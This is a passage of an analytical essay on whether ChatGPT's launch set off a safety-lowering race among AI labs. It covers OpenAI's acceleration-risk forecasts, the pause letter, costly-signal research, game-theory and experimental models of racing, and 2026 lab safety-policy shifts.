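OpenAI was one of the first to write about the danger that its own releases might contribute to a race. On 14 March 2023, three and a half months after launching ChatGPT, it released GPT-4 with a long report on the model's risks. One was what OpenAI called acceleration risk, the danger that racing between developers lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and leaves less time before more powerful AI arrives.

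OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety research and testing before the release. It also recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than OpenAI had given GPT-3. OpenAI published no figures for either effect, called the method experimental, and did not say whether the forecasts had changed its schedule.

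OpenAI added that, judging by recent releases, quiet publicity may do little to limit acceleration when a product makes new abilities easy to use. It didn't name ChatGPT, but the description fits the chatbot, which it had launched as a research preview. The timing is awkward because OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4's release since early August 2022 and launched ChatGPT while holding GPT-4 back, partly to avoid a race. Perhaps nobody there thought a chatbot built on an older model could accelerate anything, which would fit the low bets on its first week.

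Eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, published an open letter asking labs to stop training more powerful systems for six months. The letter, which described the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race", drew more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signatories. Almost none had much hope of a pause, and several blamed competition rather than the people building the models. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust each other to keep to it. The sample's agreement about the pace of AI is unsurprising because everyone in it had signed the letter.

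People argued about the launch itself, and Roose's column had little effect on the debate. Struckman and Kupiec cite Roose on Google's code red, but their source is his interview with Pichai of 31 March 2023 rather than the column. Sison and colleagues cite the column for OpenAI's market value. Neither citation is evidence that Roose's argument changed anyone's mind about racing.

### ChatGPT as an unintended signal

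In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner used the launch of ChatGPT as a case study in a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was still on OpenAI's board. The paper was about costly signals, which are statements or actions that will harm the sender if it fails to follow through. That risk gives outsiders more reason to believe the sender.

They described four kinds of cost a company can take on. It can tie its hands with a public commitment, or sink costs at the start, for instance in testing facilities. It can also accept installment costs, which come later, or reducible costs, such as investments in models that are easier to interpret, which it incurs up front but may recover.

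According to Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, researchers received OpenAI's risk report on GPT-4 well, but it did less to convince a wider audience that the company was serious about safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had published no such detailed testing for ChatGPT, presumably because its customers were already using GPT-3.5. The launch created urgency inside large technology companies, and competitors tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews, as Google did with its "green lane." Imbrie, Daniels and Toner found the result strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

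"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contrasted the launch of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude, which it classed as an installment cost. It argued that by waiting, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur.

Google's looser reviews are good evidence that the launch changed safety procedures at one company, but weaker evidence that Google's products became more dangerous. The praise for Anthropic's restraint looks weaker in light of what emerged later, because a signal has to reach the people who need to be reassured. The restraint may have impressed policymakers afterwards, but if Hao is right about the false rumour, it did not reassure OpenAI in November 2022.

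The paper also came up in coverage of Altman's firing. A comment on the forum post *OpenAI facts from a weekend* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that described it as "touting the safety practices" of a competitor. Toner later said that the press had overplayed it. That same month, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, also spoke of a race to the bottom. In the institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, she was less concerned about distant catastrophes than about companies selling products before anyone fully understood how they behave.

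### The case for releasing early

Someone can accept most of this and still think that OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT benefited the world. Businesses were already using GPT-3.5, so ChatGPT mainly let the public see what language models could do. People first used the technology in a fairly weak form, when its mistakes were easy to notice and usually did little harm. Teachers learned about machine-written homework before GPT-4 made it better. This is the argument for iterative deployment, and it gets stronger the faster AI improves, because a society that first encounters chatbots when they are much more capable has less time to adjust.

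The launch also got the attention of governments, including China's. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders anxious about losing ground to the United States and about threats to the regime's ideology, and that they responded with measures to regulate generative AI. The rules of July 2023 require companies to file their algorithms and undergo security assessments. Governments would probably not have acted so soon without a product that millions of people were using.

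Similar products were also close to release. Anthropic had Claude, and Pichai thought Google would have released a chatbot within months anyway. If so, OpenAI could have delayed public chatbots only briefly by waiting, and a company less interested in explaining the risks might have released one first.

Each of these points has a good reply. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that developers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there may be a future in which "you only have one shot". Learning from weak systems helps only if the lessons carry over to strong ones. In China, ChatGPT gave Beijing a reason to regulate its companies, but rivalry also encouraged it to go easy on them. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the final Chinese rules dropped a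 blanket licensing requirement from the draft, and connects this leniency with China's wish to keep up.

The claim that similar products were close also weakens the rest of the case for early release, because it implies that ChatGPT brought forward both the race and the warning by only a few months. Defenders of early release must then show that those months helped schools, regulators and safety researchers more than they helped the labs. OpenAI's forecasters did not settle this, since they estimated how a delay would affect acceleration, not what society would lose.

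### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Another objection is to the phrase "arms race." In an arms race, states build weapons against each other and nearly everyone would be safer if they all stopped, whereas companies competing for customers tend to make products better and cheaper. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had agreed in 2022 to keep their chatbots off the market, competition authorities might well have called it a cartel. Much of what Roose described, including a large investment and a rush to match a popular product, is ordinary business behavior.

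Scholars had been making related objections for years, mostly about rivalry between states, where the phrase "arms race" should fit better. Abiri lists several, including Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* (2021) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025).

The name "arms race" matters because people act on it. In *A Race to Extinction* (Harvard International Review, 2023), Sam Meacham argued that the mere perception of an arms race may lead companies and governments to cut corners. By 2025, American politicians were using the race with China as a reason not to regulate. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. OpenAI told the US government that state AI laws could hurt American competitiveness and national security. Abiri calls the belief behind these arguments the "Regulation Sacrifice" and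 replies that a lead gained this way doesn't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

None of this refutes the claim about safety, because companies can compete in ways that make products less safe if buyers cannot judge the danger or if other people bear it. "Race" fairly describes what happened after ChatGPT, but "arms" suggests hostile states, which fits the winter of 2022–23 badly.

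### How a false rumour can be enough

An invented example makes it easier to see what it would mean for competition to have pushed OpenAI into launching. Suppose a lab has a chatbot ready. If it waits and its rival also holds back, it can improve the product, and it gains 10. If it waits and the rival launches first, it gains only 2. If it launches now, it gains 7 whatever the rival does. Call the chance that the rival will launch *p*. Waiting is then worth, on average,

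10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p*,

and launching is better when 7 is more than 10 − 8*p*, that is, when *p* is above 3/8.

Say the lab first thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will launch. Waiting is worth 8.4, so it waits. Then it hears a rumour and raises its estimate to 40%. It still thinks the rival will probably hold back, but waiting is now worth only 6.8, so it launches. If the rumour was false and the rival was waiting, the lab gets 7 and the rival gets 2, when both could have had 10.

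If coming second were worth 6 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 3/4, and the lab would need a much more convincing rumour before it launched. If launching were worth 11, the lab would launch even if it were certain that its rival would wait. Forbes' account of the launch is a little closer to the second case, since OpenAI may have had less to gain from waiting than the example assumes.

### An experiment and a model from 2026

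Real people do not always weigh payoffs this neatly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a participant one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised a participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of being the last.

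The data did not support the two researchers' main predictions, which they had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, Fernández Domingos and Han found that, other things being equal, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, being ahead made an unsafe choice less likely, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113).

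The participants' reaction to their opponents resembles what Hao reported about OpenAI, but they saw what their opponents had actually done, while OpenAI had only a rumour. They also bore all the risk of their own unsafe choices, whereas a careless AI company can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Because every pair was racing and there was no group without competition for comparison, the experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful, let alone that it did so at OpenAI in 2022.

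*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models three frontier labs that each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Reaching higher capability earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, so each lab gives too little weight to the danger it adds. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain.

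Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for the prize, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the contest and the shared danger. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

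The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race that fast. The model shows how much a common rule could change that scenario, but it is not separate evidence that the scenario is right. We can also learn little from it about November 2022, because Gan's labs choose a steady rate of research over many months, while OpenAI was deciding when to release a system it had already trained.

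Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another recent model with a more hopeful result, in which a company that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously can lead its competitors to slow down too. That commitment has to be convincing, and OpenAI seems to have had no firm assurance about Anthropic's plans in 2022.

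### From a "significant lead" to a six-week delay

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a comment from one who thought there were "very easy things" that industry could do to cool race dynamics. But in February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). It would now delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in The Next Web). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company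 Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

Anthropic's new condition depends on what it believes about its rivals, as does the lab's choice in the invented example. If Anthropic believed a report that a competitor had caught up, it would no longer be bound to wait, even if the report was false.

In August, OpenAI paused some work on its models after finding that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on how fast they develop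 AI.

By the end of November, both companies were proposing to limit the pace of AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed up a September essay that had called for a slowdown. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He also proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed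 that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

These proposals address the distrust that Kuipers described in 2023, because they would also bind competitors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay but thought it did not go far enough. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.
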